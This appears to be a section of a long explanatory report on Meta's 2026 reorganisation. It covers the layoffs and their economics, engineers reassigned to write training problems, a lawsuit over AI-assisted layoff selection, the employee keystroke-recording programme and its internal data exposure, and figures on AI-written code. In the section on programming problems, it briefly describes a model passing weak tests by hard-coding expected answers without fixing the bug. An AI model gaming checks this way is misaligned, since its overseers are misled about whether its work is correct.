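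Gale sent a second memo on Monday 18 May, two days before the layoffs, announcing that 7,000 people would move to new AI-related jobs. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026) quotes her description of the new structure as "flatter", with "smaller teams". Meta then told staff to work from home on the day of the layoffs and sent the notices early in the morning in each region. Some people received theirs at 4 a.m., according to IBTimes UK's *Meta First Asked Employees to Work From Home*.

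### Severance and who lost their jobs

The cuts fell most heavily on engineering and product teams, IBTimes UK reported. In the US, Meta offered 16 weeks of base pay, two more weeks for each year of service, and 18 months of health coverage, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta shifts 7,000 employees into four new AI units* (2026).

Wiessner reported for Reuters that the laid-off employees lost access to Meta's systems on 20 May but stayed on the payroll, and that their separations would begin nine weeks later, on 22 July. US law generally requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Because the separations had not yet begun, Meta's headcount at the end of June still included about 8,000 people who were leaving.

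Meta had already laid off about 1,500 people in Reality Labs in January 2026 and roughly 700 across several departments in March, according to SiliconANGLE. Together with the first round of Project OT, these layoffs cut about 10,200 jobs in five months, or 13% of Meta's staff at the end of 2025. Meta had cut more than 21,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023.

### Could the layoffs pay for AI?

In her April memo, Gale wrote that the layoffs were meant to make Meta more efficient and to "offset the other investments we're making". She did not name the investments in that sentence. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026) took them to be Meta's spending on AI, which is the obvious reading given the size of that spending.

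Most of that money is capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lasting assets such as data centres and chips. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 April that Meta expected its capital expenditure for the year to be $115–135 billion, nearly double the 2025 total. Meta has since raised the lower end of that forecast three times. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) gives the latest forecast, issued with Meta's third-quarter results.

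| Date of report | Meta's forecast of capital spending in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | $115–135 billion | Fortune |
| 19 May | $125–145 billion | SiliconANGLE |
| Late August | At least $130 billion | The Next Web |
| 21 October | $135–145 billion | Xinhua |

Meta has not published an estimate of what the layoffs saved, so any figure depends on the average employee's cost in salary, shares, bonus and benefits. The table below shows three values for that cost, including the $400,000 used earlier for illustration. It assumes that the people laid off cost as much as the average employee and that Meta replaces none of them. It compares a full year's saving with $140 billion, the middle of the October forecast.

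| Assumed cost per employee | Saving from 8,000 layoffs | Saving with 6,000 closed vacancies included | Share of $140 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $2.0 billion | $3.5 billion | 1.4–2.5% |
| $400,000 | $3.2 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.3–4.0% |
| $600,000 | $4.8 billion | $8.4 billion | 3.4–6.0% |

The lower percentage in each row counts only the layoffs. Closing a vacancy avoids a planned cost but doesn't reduce Meta's existing costs.

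On any of these assumptions, the saving is small compared with Meta's capital spending, which came to $34.91 billion in the third quarter, or about $380 million a day. A year's saving of $3.2 billion would pay for between eight and nine days of that spending. Between 24 April and 19 May, before anyone had received a layoff notice, the capital spending forecast rose by $10 billion, about three times the year's saving.

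Meta would also have saved little in 2026. An employee with five years' service who left on 22 July would have received severance equal to their base pay until about 20 January 2027. Meta could have saved sooner on shares the employee would otherwise have earned, but not much on salary.

A better argument for Meta's explanation is that companies spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life when they calculate profit, but count salaries in full each year. If the average asset lasts five years, $140 billion of spending reduces annual profit by $28 billion, and a payroll saving of $3.2 billion offsets 11% of that. The saving also recurs every year, but so does the spending, and a second year of spending at the same level would double the reduction in annual profit.

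Cash had become tighter too. Meta's free cash flow, the money left after operating costs and capital spending, fell to minus $2.12 billion in the third quarter from $10.63 billion a year earlier, Xinhua reports. A saving of $0.8 billion a quarter would cover more than a third of the $2.12 billion shortfall. "Offset" is therefore fair if it means softening the effect on Meta's accounts. SiliconANGLE goes too far in saying the cash freed by the cuts was "heading straight into AI", as if the layoffs had financed the data centres.

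In April, Susan Li, the chief financial officer, gave investors a different reason for confidence. She said Meta was using AI tools to raise productivity and could see the effect "in the accelerating output from our engineers" (quoted by SiliconANGLE). Her explanation is closer to the thinking behind Project OT than the memo's appeal to other investments, because it implies Meta could manage with fewer engineers regardless of how much it spent on data centres.

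### The four new units

The transfers affected 7,000 people, almost as many as the layoffs. Together, the two moved about 15,000 people, 19% of the company, out of their old teams in one week.

According to SiliconANGLE, the 7,000 transferred staff went to four units: Applied AI Engineering, Agent Transformation Accelerator XFN, Central Analytics, and Enterprise Solutions. ("XFN" is Meta's abbreviation for "cross-functional".) The first two belonged to chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth's "AI For Work" programme. Central Analytics was to track how productive Meta's internal agents were. All four would have fewer layers of management than the rest of Meta.

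Meta set up Applied AI Engineering in March, before the May memo. The Philadelphia Inquirer put the unit's size at around 2,000 people in May, while reports in June gave about 6,500. Both figures can be right if the first dates from before most of the transfers and the second from after them. In that case, about 4,500 of the 7,000 would have gone to Applied AI Engineering and the other 2,500 to the remaining three units. Meta has not published a breakdown, and some reports may have used "Applied AI" loosely for more than one unit. Tech Brew, for example, describes all the transfers as going to a single division called Applied AI.

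Many of the engineers had no choice about joining. Tech Brew writes that they "weren't recruited so much as conscripted", and employees spoke of a draft. The May memo had described groups working on AI products, including agents and apps, but much of the work in Applied AI Engineering was writing programming problems and other training data. One worker called the unit "literally the gulag", and The Next Web reports that many others complained in internal posts that the work was rote.

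At $400,000 each, the unit's 6,500 people cost $2.6 billion a year, about four-fifths of what Meta would save by laying off 8,000. Meta could have laid these people off as well if it had only wanted to cut costs, so it evidently thought their work was worth paying for.

### Why programming problems help to train a model

A model can learn a lot about programming from existing code, but reading code doesn't give it practice at finding and fixing bugs. Developers therefore also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Such a problem usually includes a task description, starting code, and automated tests that a correct solution must pass.

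Suppose an engineer writes a problem about a calendar app that shows meetings an hour late after the clocks change. The model gets the code and has to fix it. It makes several attempts, and a program runs the tests on each one. Training then makes the model more likely to write the kind of code that passed and less likely to write the kind that failed. This method is called reinforcement learning. Nobody has to mark the attempts by hand, so the model can practise on one problem many times.

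How much the model learns depends on the difficulty of the problem. In one common version of the method, a passing attempt scores 1 and a failing attempt scores 0, and the training program subtracts the group's average score from each. If two attempts out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempts count for +0.75 and the others for −0.25, and the model can learn from the difference. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every attempt counts for zero and the model learns nothing.

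Useful problems are therefore ones that the model solves only sometimes. As the model improves, old problems become too easy and engineers have to write harder ones. This may explain why Meta wanted thousands of people for the job and why they found it repetitive.

Experienced engineers are valuable here because a model trained with weak tests learns bad habits. If the tests for the calendar app check only three dates, a model can pass by writing in the answers for those dates without fixing the fault. An engineer who has repaired similar faults knows which other cases to check. New problems are also better than old ones from the internet, because the model may already have been trained on the published solutions and can repeat them.

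Meta could have bought such problems from outside suppliers. Its own engineers had the advantage of knowing how faults arise in very large systems, but writing problems took them away from maintaining those systems.

### Effects on the teams and Bosworth's admission

By the end of May, the layoffs and transfers had reduced some engineering units by as much as 30%, compared with an average of 19% across the company. Because Meta had closed its vacancies in April, these units could not count on hiring replacements.

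In June, Bosworth admitted in an internal memo that the company had done an "atrocious job" of introducing the reorganisation. According to Tech Brew's summary of a Wired report, he conceded that Meta had explained the change badly, but the company largely stood by the change itself. Bosworth did not say that Meta had moved too many engineers or given them the wrong work.

By then, the anger in Applied AI Engineering was obvious. During a livestreamed staff meeting, one employee demanded that someone pass on a crude insult to a Meta AI executive. Zuckerberg suggested a company hackathon, a short event where employees build software together, to bring teams closer, but staff reacted badly to the idea.

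A more useful concession was that Meta would let engineers in the unit apply for other jobs in the company. Some could return to product work this way, but only if another team had a vacancy and chose them. Meta had closed 6,000 open roles, so there were fewer vacancies than in the spring. A general right to return would have undone much of the transfer if as many people wanted to leave as the complaints suggest.

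Meta defended the unit's work in its August reply to Reuters, saying that data the unit produced had helped train a model released in July. This is some evidence that the engineers' work was useful, but it doesn't show how much they contributed. To measure that, Meta would have to compare the model with one trained without their data, then weigh any improvement against the unit's cost and any damage to the teams the engineers had left.

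### The lawsuit over medical and family leave

On 13 July, 26 of the people Meta had selected for the layoffs sued the company in federal court in California. They say Meta used AI systems to choose whom to cut, and that these systems disadvantaged people who had taken medical, parental or family leave. Wiessner wrote that the case appeared to be the first against a major US company over the alleged use of AI in layoffs.

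The complaint describes a "constellation" of internal systems. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) lists them as Metamate, an internal AI assistant; "second brain" agents trained on employees' own messages and documents; productivity scores based on keystrokes, screens and email; AI tools for performance reviews; and dashboards showing how many tokens each person used. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process, so a token count roughly measures how much someone uses AI.

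According to the plaintiffs, Meta did not suspend these measures while people were away. For example, if two employees each use 10 million tokens per month of work, over six months one who works throughout will use 60 million, and one who takes three months of parental leave will use 30 million. A ranking by total would put the second far behind, even though their averages per month worked are equal. *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't*, a commentary on the case by the law firm Holland & Hart, reports one plaintiff's claim that her score for adopting AI fell because the system treated her leave as a gap. The plaintiffs also argue in their complaint that the selection affected women more than men, as Fortune (2026) reported.

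Some discrimination laws let employees challenge a rule that looks neutral without proving that the company meant to harm them. They can argue that the rule has a "disparate impact", meaning that it disadvantages a protected group much more than others and the employer cannot justify it. According to the law firm Carlton Fields, the plaintiffs make this argument about the productivity and AI-usage scores. Sellers counts 21 separate claims under federal and state law.

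Fox Business' *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers* quotes Meta as saying that the claims "lack merit and are not based on facts". Linh Doan, a human-resources director, told the court in a sworn statement that business leaders, not AI, had made every selection. She said they used documented criteria, including job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location and specialised skills, and chose none of the plaintiffs because of leave or disability.

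The two accounts are partly compatible. Performance ratings are on Doan's list, and the plaintiffs say that reviews depended partly on how much people used AI. A manager could have made the final choice, as Meta says, and still relied on a rating that a period of leave had lowered. The crucial evidence is how Meta determined the ratings and whether it adjusted them for absence. Meta has said that people, not AI, decide ratings, but that does not establish what data those people saw.

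The number of people suing, 26, is not enough to show whether the selection was biased, since they are 0.3% of those laid off and any large layoff will include people who have been on leave. A proper test would compare the rate of recent leave among those laid off with the rate among all staff. If 5% of all staff had recently taken leave, about 400 of the 8,000 people laid off should have too. A number like 800 would need explaining, although the comparison would have to allow for differences in job and location. Meta has the records needed for this test, which the plaintiffs lack.

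### The lawsuit's progress in court

The plaintiffs cannot take their main claims to a jury because they signed agreements to settle disputes with Meta through arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a court. These agreements contain a narrow exception for temporary court orders to prevent irreversible harm. Employers usually use it in trade secret disputes, according to a Reuters analysis carried by Euronext. The 26 plaintiffs used it to ask Judge William Orrick to keep them in their jobs while arbitrators considered their cases.

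Orrick refused to issue an emergency order on 17 July. He found that the plaintiffs had raised "serious questions going to the merits", a lower standard than showing they would probably win, but they also had to show harm that money could not repair. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* explains that the judge thought arbitrators could compensate them for lost pay, health insurance, leave and shares.

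Orrick was more concerned about four plaintiffs whose work visas depended on Meta. They would have up to 60 days after losing their jobs to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country, and back pay would not undo a forced departure. He ordered Meta to explain how and why it had selected those four.

Meta opposed a longer-lasting order on 10 August. It argued that the order would set "a dangerous and unworkable precedent" and that the plaintiffs could seek the same relief in the individual arbitrations they had already begun, according to MLex's *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees* (2026).

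The latest reported step is a hearing on 24 August, where Orrick said he was unlikely to grant the order because the evidence so far had not persuaded him that the plaintiffs would probably succeed (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*). He thought arbitration suited their claims better and that they could ask there for an independent audit of the layoff decisions.

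Orrick had noted in July that the plaintiffs "were not in the rooms where it happened", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is* (2026). Their difficulty in court therefore reflects what they could prove early on, before Meta had to hand over its records. An audit could supply the missing comparison between people who had taken leave and people who had not. But arbitration is confidential. Christine Webber, a lawyer who represents workers, told Reuters that an employee who proved in arbitration that a system was discriminatory would have "no way of sharing that information with other employees".

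## Recording employees' keystrokes to train agents

Programming problems help a model learn to write code, but much office work consists of clicking through forms, menus and email. Meta wanted its agents to do that work too, so it started the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) to collect training data.

### What the software recorded

A research scientist announced MCI on 21 April in an internal channel of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the unit that builds the company's AI models. According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the software would capture mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and take occasional screenshots.

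Meta gave staff a list of more than 200 apps and websites that the tool covered. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that the list included Gmail and that Andrew Bosworth advised anyone with concerns not to check personal email on a work computer. He also told employees they could not opt out on a company laptop.

Meta installed the software only in the US, but it also captured messages from other countries. If someone abroad emailed or chatted with a US colleague who had the tool on, "that activity would be captured", according to a Meta document for staff quoted in Allwork.Space's *Meta's AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026), which reprints a Reuters report.

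One employee used Anthropic's Claude to analyse MCI's log files. She concluded that Meta had attached MCI to its existing data-security software, which gave MCI access to code changes, web addresses and anything people copied and pasted, and that MCI stored this material unencrypted. Other employees repeated the analysis and got the same result. Dave Arnold, a Meta spokesman, called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to address the specific claims. Her post about the analysis later disappeared from the internal network.

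Employees also complained that MCI used up some workers' monthly home internet allowance within days. Keystrokes can't be the cause, because even a fast typist produces less than a megabyte of text a day. Screen images or a software fault are more likely.

### How recordings train an agent

An agent that operates a computer receives a goal and an image of the screen, chooses an action such as a click or a key press, sees an image of the result, and chooses again until it has finished. To choose well, it must link what is on the screen to the right next action. A recording of a skilled person working contains many examples of screens and the actions that followed, in order.

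Suppose an employee is claiming back the cost of a hotel in Berlin, and the expenses form has a dropdown menu of countries.

| On the screen | The employee's next action |
|---|---|
| An empty form with the "Country" menu closed | Clicks the arrow beside "Country" |
| An open list that starts with Afghanistan | Types "ger" |
| The same list with "Germany" highlighted | Presses Enter |
| The menu closed and showing "Germany" | Presses Tab to reach the "Amount" box |

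Meta has not published its training method, but the standard one for such data is imitation learning. The training program shows the model the goal and the first screen, and the model assigns a probability to each possible action. The program then adjusts the model to make the employee's actual choice more probable, and does the same for the other three screens. In symbols, it minimises

−Σ log *p*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *g*),

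where *g* is the goal, *s*ₜ is the screen at step *t* and *a*ₜ is the action the person took. If the model gave the click on the arrow a probability of 0.1, that step adds 2.3 to the sum. At a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.1. Unlike the programming problems in Applied AI Engineering, this method needs no automated test, because the employee's action serves as the answer.

The image matters as much as the click because software usually stores a click as a position on the screen, and what is at that position changes when the window moves. If MCI took snapshots only occasionally, many recorded actions may have had no matching image, which would make them much less useful.

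In its memo, Meta named simple actions, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, as weak points of its models. Small errors in these actions add up. An agent that gets each action right 99% of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, will complete a 50-action task only 61% of the time. At 99.9% per action, it will succeed 95% of the time.

Developers can't easily find such recordings online. According to Platformer, Alexandr Wang, who now runs Meta's superintelligence team, said in 2024 that there was "no pool of really valuable agent data." Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, mentions a report that OpenAI also sought workplace data by asking contractors to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs. A finished spreadsheet shows what good work looks like but doesn't record the steps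 that produced it.

Zuckerberg argued that Meta's own staff were the best people to record. He told a staff meeting on 30 April that models learn by "watching really smart people do things". He thought Meta's employees were, on average, much more intelligent than the contractors it could hire to produce the data. This is a weak argument for recording employees using dropdown menus, which contractors can use just as well. It is stronger for difficult work, such as tracing a fault through several systems, but a screen recording misses more of what matters in that work.

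### What the recordings leave out

The example doesn't show why the employee chose Germany. The employee may have read the country on a paper receipt or remembered the trip. A model trained on many similar recordings could learn that Germany is a common answer without learning how to find the right one.

The recording also lacks the employee's goal, unless someone adds it afterwards or another model infers it from the actions. It does not show whether the work was correct, since the finance department might reject the claim a week later. Skilled people make few mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from them. An agent that opens the wrong menu may then face a screen unlike anything in its training data.

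Collecting more data would fill some of these gaps. If the software also captured copied text and web addresses, a developer could see that the employee had opened an email from a Berlin hotel before choosing the country. The employee who analysed the log files made a similar point when she warned that Meta could build "an AI that knows which dropdown to click" and what to do next. The details that explain an action are often the most private, so a less intrusive version of MCI would also have taught the models less.

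Bosworth also wanted to capture some of the missing judgement from employees' corrections to the agents' work. In a memo of 20 April he wrote that agents should "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene" and improve as a result. A correction is more informative than an ordinary recording because it contains both the agent's mistake and a better action.

Meta also found that it was collecting too many similar recordings. In an interview filmed in late June, Bosworth said that a model needs variety and that many similar recordings amount to roughly one example, according to The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*.

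### Why employees objected

In the same April memo, Bosworth described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. Two days after MCI was announced, Meta confirmed the May layoffs. Some employees feared that they were training their own replacements, and anyone laid off on 20 May could have supplied training material for Meta's models for up to four weeks.

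Reuters later revealed that executives planned to hand much of the daily work to agents under Project OT, which makes the fear look reasonable. But there is no public evidence that an agent trained on these recordings took over anyone's job.

The employees' petition against MCI focused on privacy and consent. The forum user reasonableklout reproduced its text in *Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*. The petition demanded that Meta stop collecting such data from employees, contract workers and interns, arguing that the software would inevitably pick up social security numbers and health information. It also alleged that Meta had let executives opt out and had not produced a completed privacy review when employees asked for one. Bosworth told staff that the project had completed "the usual kind" of review.

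On 12 May employees put up flyers advertising the petition in at least five US offices (Bansal, *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*, 2026). Some of the flyers called Meta an "Employee Data Extraction Factory". *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a count of more than 1,500 signatures. Bansal reported more than 1,600 in mid-June, and Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports more than 1,800.

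That is under 3% of the roughly 67,500 people who remained after the first round, although the share among US staff must be higher. The number of signatures probably understates the opposition, because the petition listed signers' names and job titles while Meta was choosing whom to lay off.

### The June concessions

Meta made some concessions on 2 June. Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Superintelligence Labs, told employees they could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for an exemption. His team had also reduced the software's drain on laptop batteries. According to Tolomia, full exemptions were for remote workers with limited bandwidth, people who regularly handled sensitive information, and people who couldn't easily keep a laptop plugged in.

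Employees could use the pause button to pause recording of their own screens, but they had to remember to press it before opening anything private. It did not protect someone whose message arrived on a colleague's computer while the software there was recording.

Kasriel and Bosworth explained the concessions differently. In his memo, quoted in Allwork.Space's *Meta Scales Back Employee Tracking Plan After Internal Backlash* (2026), Kasriel wrote that Meta had "heard your concerns" about personal data, battery life and control. Bosworth later said Meta had widened the opt-outs because variety in the data mattered more than volume. He dated the change to a couple of weeks after the launch and described the pause button as an "infinite pause", but the memo came six weeks after the launch and limited each pause to half an hour. Kasriel's account is more reliable, since he wrote it at the time.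 If much of the data was repetitive, Meta could let people opt out without losing much, but that doesn't explain why it decided to.

### Why Meta paused the programme

Meta paused MCI because employees throughout the company could access the programme's data. Staff had discovered the problem on 18 June, and engineers issued a fix within four hours, but it did not work, according to Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach*. On 22 June an engineer sent a security notice saying the data was still exposed, and Meta stopped the recording that day.

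The notice mentioned 45,000 tables in Hive, a system for storing and searching very large datasets. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that the tables included private conversations, full prompts and "people and performance data". Bosworth said that a researcher working with a processed version of the data had put it in the wrong place, and that there was no outside breach. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

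The suspension seems to have been a response to the leak more than to the protest, although Business Standard cites both the leak and growing resistance from employees. Meta had kept recording for almost six weeks after the flyers appeared, and had responded to the protest with the pause button. WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* reports that employees filled internal forums with angry comments on 22 June before Meta acted. These comments may have hastened the decision, but they were about the exposure, and the failed fix was reason enough to stop collecting more data.

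The exposure weakened Meta's defence of the programme. Three weeks earlier, Kasriel had written that he was confident in its privacy protections, which had gone through "several layers of risk review". Bosworth now told staff that the implementation had not met the standards in the privacy review. The petition had correctly warned of "unauthorized disclosure" weeks before it happened.

Zuckerberg had assured employees that "no human is looking at or watching" what they did on their computers, according to Common Dreams. That may have been true, but thousands of colleagues could have viewed the recorded data for at least four days. He had also said that Meta removed as much content as possible, but the private conversations in the exposed tables suggest that it had removed little.

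Meta's promise not to use the data in performance assessments is harder to check. The tables contained performance data, but that doesn't show that Meta broke the promise, because the software could have recorded a manager writing a review. The employees suing over the May layoffs allege that Meta scored productivity from keystrokes and screens, but they have not publicly shown that those scores came from MCI.

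### The law in the US and Europe

American law gave employees little protection from monitoring. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters in April that there is "no limit on worker surveillance" at the federal level, and that state laws at most require employers to tell workers about it in general terms. The petition also cited California's privacy laws, which give employees the right to see, correct and delete their personal data. These rights restrict how a company uses recordings more than its ability to make them.

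European law is much stricter. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company needs a legal basis for processing personal data and must say what it collects. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, thought MCI would probably violate the GDPR. German courts allow keystroke logging only in exceptional cases, such as suspicion of a serious crime. Italy bans electronic monitoring of productivity, although Meta could argue that it was collecting the data to train models, not to measure productivity.

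Meta kept the software off European computers, but it still captured messages from Europe. Kleanthi Sardeli of the privacy group NOYB argued that even limited capture could break the GDPR's "purpose limitation" rule, because employees write chat messages to get work done and training an AI model on them is incompatible with that purpose. Meta told the Irish regulator, which oversees it in the EU, that neither European employees' data nor screen content was part of the tool's "primary purpose", which left open whether the tool collected them.

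Meta also told staff that it had "dissociated" the data from employees' identities, so it could not find or delete one person's records. The GDPR lets people ask a company to erase their personal data, but this right does not cover truly anonymous data. A chat that names the people in it can still identify them. All these legal views come from comments to journalists, and a court or regulator might disagree.

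### Whether the recording resumed

Kasriel said in June that Meta would restart MCI only when it was confident in its data protection. He added that the company had already gathered enough data to judge the tool's long-term value, so it had little reason to hurry. In mid-September, Business Standard described the programme as still suspended but not cancelled.

Meta has indicated that taking part would be optional if MCI returned. It has not said whether employees would have to opt in or opt out, and far more would probably take part if they had to opt out. It also has not said whether it trained any model on the recordings it made between April and June.

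## What Meta's own figures showed about AI-written code

Meta's engineers were already using AI tools heavily for programming while the company was recording office work to train future agents. By June 2026, Meta had figures on the results. These figures are the most direct evidence of whether much smaller teams could have kept up with the work.

### The four figures

In early June, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth wrote in an internal post that code changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220% in a year. A code change is one edit, of any size, by an engineer or an agent to the company's shared code. The number of new or upgraded features that reached users had risen only 36%. Cornelißen (2026), in *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features*, attributes both figures to Bosworth's post, while The Next Web and TechSpot clearly attribute only the first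 to him.

The other two figures come from internal posts with no named author or date. Major technical and security incidents, including service disruptions and possible data leaks, rose 40%, and the time employees spent resolving them rose 70%. Meta declined to comment on the data.

The table sets each measure at 100 for the previous year and then compares the measures with one another.

| Measure | Year before | 2026 | Change |
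|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | 100 | 320 | +220% |
| User-facing changes | 100 | 136 | +36% |
| Major incidents | 100 | 140 | +40% |
| Time spent resolving incidents | 100 | 170 | +70% |
| User-facing changes per code change | 100 | 42.5 | −57.5% |
| Incidents per code change | 100 | 44 | −56% |
| Incidents per user-facing change | 100 | 103 | +3% |
| Time per incident | 100 | 121 | +21% |
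| Time on incidents per user-facing change | 100 | 125 | +25% |

Per code change, Meta delivered less than half as many user-facing changes as a year earlier, but it also had less than half as many major incidents. If each code change had been as risky as before, major incidents would have more than tripled. The figures therefore don't show that AI wrote more dangerous code than people did. The lower incident rate doesn't show that AI's code was safer, because many of the extra changes may have been too small to break anything important.

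The number of incidents hardly changed relative to what users received, but the average incident took up 21% more staff time. Outages didn't necessarily last longer, since Meta may have put more people to work on each one.

### What the figures may have counted

The first two figures may cover different code. Bosworth's 220% was for internal platforms and infrastructure, which Meta's engineers build on and users never see directly, while the 36% was for features in Meta's products. An engineer who improves a database tool adds to the first figure but usually not to the second, however useful the work is.

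Engadget describes the first group more narrowly, as Meta's "AI software platforms and infrastructure". If that is right, the number of changes would have risen sharply even without AI-written code, because Meta was spending well over $100 billion on AI infrastructure that year and needed software to run it. The other accounts leave out the word "AI", so Engadget's wording may just be loose.

Cornelißen concludes that Meta's code production more than tripled, which assumes that the 220% increase applies to the whole company. If it applies only to internal platforms, and if these had accounted for a fifth of all code changes the year before while changes to all other code rose 36%, total code changes would have risen by 73%. The gap between code and features would then be much smaller. The table's ratios per code change are reliable only if the 220% is typical of Meta's code.

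Meta has also published no absolute numbers. This matters most for major incidents, because a rise from 10 to 14 could easily be chance, but a rise from 500 to 700 could not. It is unclear whether the posts compared single months or longer periods, and whether all four figures covered the same period.

### Why more code need not mean more product

A coding agent mainly speeds up writing the code, which is one step in releasing a feature. Someone first has to decide that the feature is worth building. After an engineer or agent writes the code, a colleague reviews it, automated tests run, and the team combines it with other people's changes before releasing it.

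Suppose a feature used to take ten weeks, four for writing code and six for everything else. If AI makes coding three times as fast, the four weeks become one and a third, so the feature takes seven and a third weeks and the same team can ship 36% more features in a year. Even if coding took no time, each feature would still take six weeks, and the team could ship only 67% more.

The figures in this example are invented, but they show how a very large gain in coding can lead to only about a third more features. They don't explain the 220%. If each feature still needed as much code as before, a team that shipped 36% more features would also make only 36% more code changes. Assuming that Bosworth's two figures cover the same code, the remaining changes must have come from work that users never saw, or from splitting the same work into smaller changes.

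Some of the code changes may be repairs. When an agent introduces a fault and an engineer fixes it, Meta counts two code changes, but users receive nothing new. Agents also make it easy to try an idea and discard it, or to tidy old code that nobody previously had time for. Some of this work is valuable, and some of it will help users only later.

Review is a more obvious bottleneck. An engineer who reviews ten changes a week at 20 minutes each spends three hours and 20 minutes on them. If the number of changes grows as much as Bosworth's figure did, the same engineer needs ten hours and 40 minutes. In practice, changes wait longer, engineers read them less carefully, or an AI model reviews them instead. *AI is an Amplifier* (Harvey, 2026) also identifies code review as a bottleneck, drawing on 2025 research by DORA, a Google programme that studies software teams.

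Other companies have had to adapt their checks in similar ways. Spotify more than doubled the code changes it merged each month with the help of AI, then revised how it tested code, monitored its systems and reversed faulty releases, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

Meta has since automated more of the checking. *Catching Bugs Before They Land* (Thummala, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI models write tests for new code before it is added to the shared code. If a test passes on the old code and fails on the new, the new code has changed how the program behaves, and someone has to decide whether that was intended. People supervise the process without directing every step. This could reduce reviewers' work, though someone still has to deal with the warnings, including the false ones.

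### Targets for using AI

Meta also gave its engineers reasons to produce more AI-written code whether or not it was useful. The Week's *How aggressive is Mark Zuckerberg's AI-native push for Meta* (2026) describes leaked documents that set targets for using AI in daily coding. Particle News' *Meta accelerates AI pivot with training, coding targets and new pod roles* reports that one target for the first half of 2026 was for 65% of engineers to use AI to write over three-quarters of their committed code (code saved to the project's official history).

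An engineer who used to write four changes a month by hand could reach the 75% target by letting AI write three of them, or by still writing all four and having AI add 12 more. The second option would quadruple the number of code changes.

Meta also measured how much AI its employees used. Gergely Orosz, who wrote *The Pulse*, reports in an earlier article, *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* (2026), that engineers learned in the spring that managers would look at their token counts in performance reviews. With layoffs coming, some began using AI tools just to raise their counts. Meta had an internal leaderboard for token use, and Orosz cites a total of 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, or roughly 770 million per employee.

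Orosz thinks much of this use was senseless, but he relies on conversations with engineers, and the token count doesn't measure how much of it produced useful work. Meta's response partly supports his view. On 12 June, The Information reported that the company had told staff it would limit their token use because its AI costs had reached billions of dollars. Only weeks earlier, it had been pushing them to adopt the tools.

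### How large a staff cut the gain could support

If output per person rises by a fraction *g*, a team can shrink by 1 − 1/(1 + *g*) and still produce as much as before. Measured by user-facing changes, output per person rose 36%, so a team could shrink by at most about 26% without producing less. To maintain total output after a 60% cut, output per person would have to be 2.5 times its old level.

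The next table shows what teams of different sizes would produce if every remaining person delivered 36% more than the year before.

| Share of the team lost | Corresponding case | Output (year before = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Company-wide layoffs in May | 122 |
| 19% | Average loss from layoffs and transfers in May | 110 |
| 26.5% | Break-even point | 100 |
| 30% | Hardest-hit engineering units by the end of May | 95 |
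| 60% | Most drastic scenario | 54 |

On this measure, Meta's gains were large enough to make up for the first round of cuts, but a team cut by 60% would have delivered only about half as much as before. A cut of around 25%, the low end of the human-resources executive's projection, would have used up almost all of the gain. However, that projection covered all of Meta's staff, and a count of new features can't be used to estimate how many lawyers or recruiters the company needs.

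The size of the cut that the formula supports depends heavily on how output is measured. A rise of 220% would support a cut of 69%, so a planner who treated code changes as output would have concluded that a 60% cut was safe. There is no public evidence that Meta's planners reasoned this way, and they drew up the scenarios months before Bosworth's post.

The estimate of 26% assumes, among other things, that all user-facing changes are equally valuable. Agents are probably most helpful with small, well-defined improvements, so the additional changes may be worth less. If they are worth half as much on average, output has risen by 18%, and the largest cut is 15%.

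The estimate also ignores the possibility that repair work after incidents might not shrink when the team does. The 36% already allows for the time engineers lost to repairs in 2026, since they could have spent it on features. But suppose repairs took up 17 of every 100 working hours that year. The other 83 hours then produced an output of 136, compared with 100 the year before. An output of 100 would take 61 hours, and 17 hours of repairs would bring the total to 78, so the largest possible cut would be 22%. It would be smaller still for a team that maintains unreliable systems.

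AI may not have produced the entire gain. Employees who feared for their jobs had a strong reason to work longer and to finish things their managers would notice, and a company can't count on that extra effort every year. If AI produced two-thirds of the gain, its share supports a cut of 19%.

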